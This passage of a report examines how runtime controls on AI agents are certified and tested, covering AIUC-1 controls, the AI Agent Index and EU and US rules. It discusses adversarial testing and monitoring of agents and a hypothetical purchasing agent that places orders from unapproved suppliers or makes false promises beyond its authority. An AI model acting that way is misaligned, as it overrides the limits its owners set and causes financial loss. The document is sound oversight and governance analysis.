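4. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and looks for problems such as unsafe tool calls and leaked data.
5. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

Most companies finish in four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

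Accredited auditors give different accounts of what they examine. Sensiba says an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. BSI says its part is to audit governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Both firms sell these audits, and a buyer can learn what the auditor examined only by asking for the report.

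In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the certification. The supplier chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. AIUC accredits those auditors itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 works through accredited certification bodies. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible.

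Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. That gives AIUC a reason to care about large losses that customers notice and claim for, but it gives much less protection against losses that nobody may ever discover, such as the EUR 600 that the company overpaid for monitors.

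Schellman says it only assesses companies and never advises them on closing gaps. AIUC does not separate these roles, because it helps a company fix its agent and then tests the result.

### Control B006 on unauthorised actions

The requirement closest to runtime control is B006, "Prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". It requires safeguards that keep an agent within its intended scope and privileges. AIUC included the full text of its July 2026 release with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

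AIUC divides the measures under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Under B006, a company should:

- restrict the agent to its authorised scope, for example with a list of approved services, gateway rules or separate network zones;
- monitor the agent and raise an alert when it crosses a security boundary, for example by trying to reach an unauthorised system.

A company may add further safeguards. AIUC's examples are isolated workspaces, checks for unauthorised changes to tool descriptions, scans of configuration files, and hooks that check each tool call against a policy before the call runs.

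So a company could follow both "should" statements without a policy engine that judges individual calls. Suppose the purchasing agent can reach only the purchasing system, the contract database and its email account, and staff receive an alert if it tries to reach anything else. If the agent orders EUR 9,000 worth of monitors from an unapproved supplier, no network restriction blocks the order and staff receive no alert, because the agent used a system it was allowed to use.

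Requirement D003 fits this case better. Under it, a company should restrict tool calls to approved functions, validate their parameters before they run, limit their rate, cap transactions and keep records. Human approval for sensitive operations is optional. A related requirement, D004, calls for outside tests of tool calls at least every three months. A buyer who asks only about B006 because of its title could miss the controls that matter most for orders.

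Joshi and colleagues observe that standards such as AIUC-1 define what a company has to achieve but leave the runtime mechanism open. This flexibility is useful because a gateway suits some agents and a hook in the harness suits others, but it also means that two certified agents can have very different protection. One company might check every call against written rules, while another might have only a short list of permitted services and an alert that somebody reads the next morning.

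OWASP's *AIUC-1* (May 2026) compares the AIUC-1 standard with OWASP's ten agentic risks and identifies eight areas that may need new or stronger requirements. They include agent identity, containment at runtime and proof of where an agent's components came from. AIUC's July release mentions verifiable agent identities and isolated workspaces, but only as optional measures.

### What the buyer of the purchasing agent would learn

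Suppose the purchasing agent's supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate. The standard's requirements correspond to Koch's five purchasing rules only in part:

| Purchasing rule | Closest provision in AIUC-1 | What the buyer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Validation of tool parameters (D003) | Whether the agent's controls use the buyer's current list |
| Human approval above EUR 5,000 | Transaction caps; human approval is a "may" (D003) | Whether a person approves larger orders, and how split orders count |
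| Access only to necessary systems | Restrictions on services and data (B006 and A003) | Which permissions the buyer's own staff have granted |
| Fair and explainable ranking | Nothing on supplier ranking; outside tests of risks that the customer defines (C012) | Whether anyone has tested the ranking |
| Traceable and replayable actions | Activity logs (E015) | Whether the log contains every order |

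The buyer could conclude from the certificate that an AIUC-accredited auditor found enough evidence, at the time of the audit, that a particular agent met the applicable parts of the standard. The buyer would also know that AIUC had tested the agent. The certificate would not establish that every order passes through a control, that the agent resists attacks outside the tests, or that the buyer's own rules are loaded and correct. It also might not show that staff can stop the agent, because the requirement to let users pause or stop it (C009) is optional.

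AIUC itself made a similar point when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates don't show whether a particular use is properly configured and controlled in a customer's environment. It also wants regulators to distinguish certification, which shows conformity with set criteria, from an assessment of the controls on one deployment. In its view, neither should imply a guarantee of safety.

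A certificate may be irrelevant to a buyer if the audit did not cover the version of the agent the buyer uses. For example, the supplier might have certified a version that only compares prices, while the buyer uses one that drafts orders. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

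AIUC's example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund shows what better evidence would look like. For the purchasing agent, the buyer would ask for the settings that restrict the order tool, the spending limits, the records of tool calls, and the results of tests in which testers tried to place forbidden orders. The test report should also cover what failed, how the supplier fixed it and whether the testers tried again. The buyer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

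Suppliers may hesitate to hand over some of this material. Another AIUC-1 requirement, B003, is that companies should limit public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics that could help attackers. Suppliers can still share test results in confidence, but outsiders won't be able to compare them with competitors' results.

### What suppliers publish about outside tests

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the best count of published tests. They searched public sources up to the end of 2025 for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for building business agents.

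They found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 others. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not only the model inside it.

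General certificates were much more common. The researchers found documented compliance standards for all but five agents, including SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. HubSpot's platform for building business agents, for example, had a SOC 2 report, and an outside firm had tested it with a simulated attack, but HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results.

The index measures what companies publish rather than how safe their agents are. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents, and a company may have commissioned tests that it keeps private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index covers agents but not the products that control them, and it leaves out tests published after its cut-off.

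To choose between governance products, buyers need a test that runs the same agent, rules and attacks against each one. Outside tests of individual products can't provide this comparison. Compass Security tested only Microsoft's identity product, and Ji and colleagues tested only Claude Code's auto mode. Trajectory Labs compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, but Anthropic commissioned the work.

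A large customer could run its own comparison during a trial period, but it would need a fairly large set of test cases. If one product blocked 48 of 50 forbidden orders and another blocked 45, the difference could easily be due to chance. The customer should first check whether the contract allows it to attack a hosted product and share the results with other customers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. As Fini's guide notes, the duties depend on how the Act classifies the system's risk. Among systems in use, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

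The high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Three groups of duties bear directly on runtime controls:

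| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Must build the system so that it can record events automatically | Must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Must design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority |
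| Serious incidents | Must report them to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them | Must inform the provider and the authorities |

Ordering monitors is not on the Act's list, so the purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. An agent that the company used to rank job applicants probably would, even with the same model, harness and gateway. The law therefore gives a buyer little help with many agents that can spend money or sign contracts.

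For most of the listed uses, the provider may also assess its own system's conformity with the Act without an outside body. That assessment must cover logging and human oversight. But the Act does not set up a separate outside test for a governance product that a deployer buys to control someone else's agent.

### US guidance for banks and work on standards

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, the statistical tools banks use to estimate things like credit losses. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's notice, excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are new and changing rapidly.

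The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank ran the purchasing agent behind a gateway with written rules, the guidance would not cover the agent and probably would not cover the rules. It might cover a statistical anomaly detector that monitored the agent. In that case, the bank's model-risk staff would, oddly, validate the detector but not the agent.

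The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents at banks are still subject to the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. The guidance itself isn't enforceable, and the OCC says a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The Financial Stability Board's draft of sound practices, published for consultation in June, deals with agents more directly. According to AIUC's response, the draft covers transaction limits, kill switches, monitoring of individual actions and customers' rights to audit their suppliers. It presents its practices as options for financial institutions to choose from.

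The most specific official advice on runtime control comes from cybersecurity agencies. Joshi and colleagues report that a joint advisory from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign allies recommends evaluating policy at every tool call, not only when the agent starts. The advisory also calls for a lasting record of what an agent did and under whose authority. It is not legally binding, but it goes further than AIUC-1, where B006 makes checking each call against a policy optional.

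NIST offers no certification for AI agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that agent standards are still being written. NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers no direct route to certification.

None of this guidance requires banks or other deployers to have an outside party test the runtime controls they buy. A customer that wants such a test has to negotiate for it or run it itself.

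### The dispute over mandatory verification

Supporters of mandatory outside checks can argue that the alternatives are weak. Customers can't inspect how a hosted control works, and its supplier benefits from describing it favourably. Periculo, an outsider, found that Microsoft's toolkit could display "governed" with no rules loaded. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the missing information in their index that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

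Careful customers also protect mainly themselves. If the purchasing agent makes a false promise to a supplier, the supplier bears some of the loss, although it had no say in which controls the agent's owner bought. Markets tend to provide too little protection for people outside a contract, which is a common argument for safety rules in other industries.

A legal duty wouldn't by itself remove the conflict of interest. If suppliers still chose and paid their auditors, the duty would guarantee those auditors more customers and might increase demand for lenient ones. A regulator could assign the auditors or set a minimum scope. Several customers could also pay for one audit together, which the Financial Stability Board's draft lists as an option for checking suppliers.

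Cost is a serious objection to certification, especially for small suppliers. Six requirements in AIUC-1 call for tests at least every quarter, though one tester may be able to cover several at once. Changes between tests add to the work. AIUC says financial institutions should consider reassessment after changes such as new models, prompts, tools, permissions or approval thresholds, and a supplier may make several of these in a month. AIUC recommends repeating only the affected tests, which lowers the cost if the supplier can show that the rest of the system is unchanged. A free open-source package may have no backer with the money to certify it.

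Auditors would also need access to confidential material. The purchasing agent's logs contain suppliers' prices, and a detailed report on failed defences could help an attacker. A company can limit both risks by letting auditors work on its premises and publishing only their conclusions. But customers will find it hard to judge a published "pass" without knowing the number and type of attacks tested.

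The standards are immature. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and Zeltser notes that it doesn't define "AI agent", so a supplier can decide what counts as one. If a law adopted the current text, companies could have to follow requirements that AIUC had already replaced. Adopting every future version instead would let AIUC, a private company with an insurance business, set legal duties.

Certificates can make customers less safe if customers rely on them instead of doing their own checks. AIUC, which would profit from wider use of certification, warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If every certified agent passed the same tests, an attack missing from those tests might work against all the agents.

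These objections are strongest against a mandatory certificate of general safety, because testers don't yet agree on how to measure it. They are weaker against a narrower duty for agents that can cause serious losses. Someone independent of the supplier could confirm that the stated rules are loaded, try a set of forbidden actions, and compare the control's log with the records of the system that receives the orders. A competent internal auditor could do this for the purchasing agent without waiting for a new standard, if the supplier gives access to the settings and logs.
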